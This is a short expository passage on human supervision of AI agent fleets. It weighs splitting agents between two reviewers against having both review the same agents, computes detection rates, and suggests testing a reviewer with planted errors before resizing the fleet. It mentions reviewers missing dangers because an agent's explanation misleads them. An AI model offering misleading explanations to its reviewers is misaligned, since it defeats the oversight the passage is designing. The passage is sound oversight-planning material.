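A second supervisor can take half the agents or check the same flags as the first. Splitting the agents reduces each person's load. Checking everything twice doubles the review time, and the benefit depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If each independently catches 70% of dangers, together they catch 91%. If the second catches only 40% of what the first misses, because both read the same misleading explanation, the total is 82%. Becker and colleagues note that experiments on having two people search for rare targets have had mixed results. It therefore makes sense to split the agents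 and reserve double checks for actions that nobody can undo.

The company can act before it is certain. If the engineer catches only 10 of 20 test errors, it could reduce the fleet from twenty agents to twelve for a month and test again. A better score the next month wouldn't prove that the fleet had been too large, since an unlucky month is usually followed by a more typical one. The company should bring the other eight agents back a few at a time and keep testing as the load increases.
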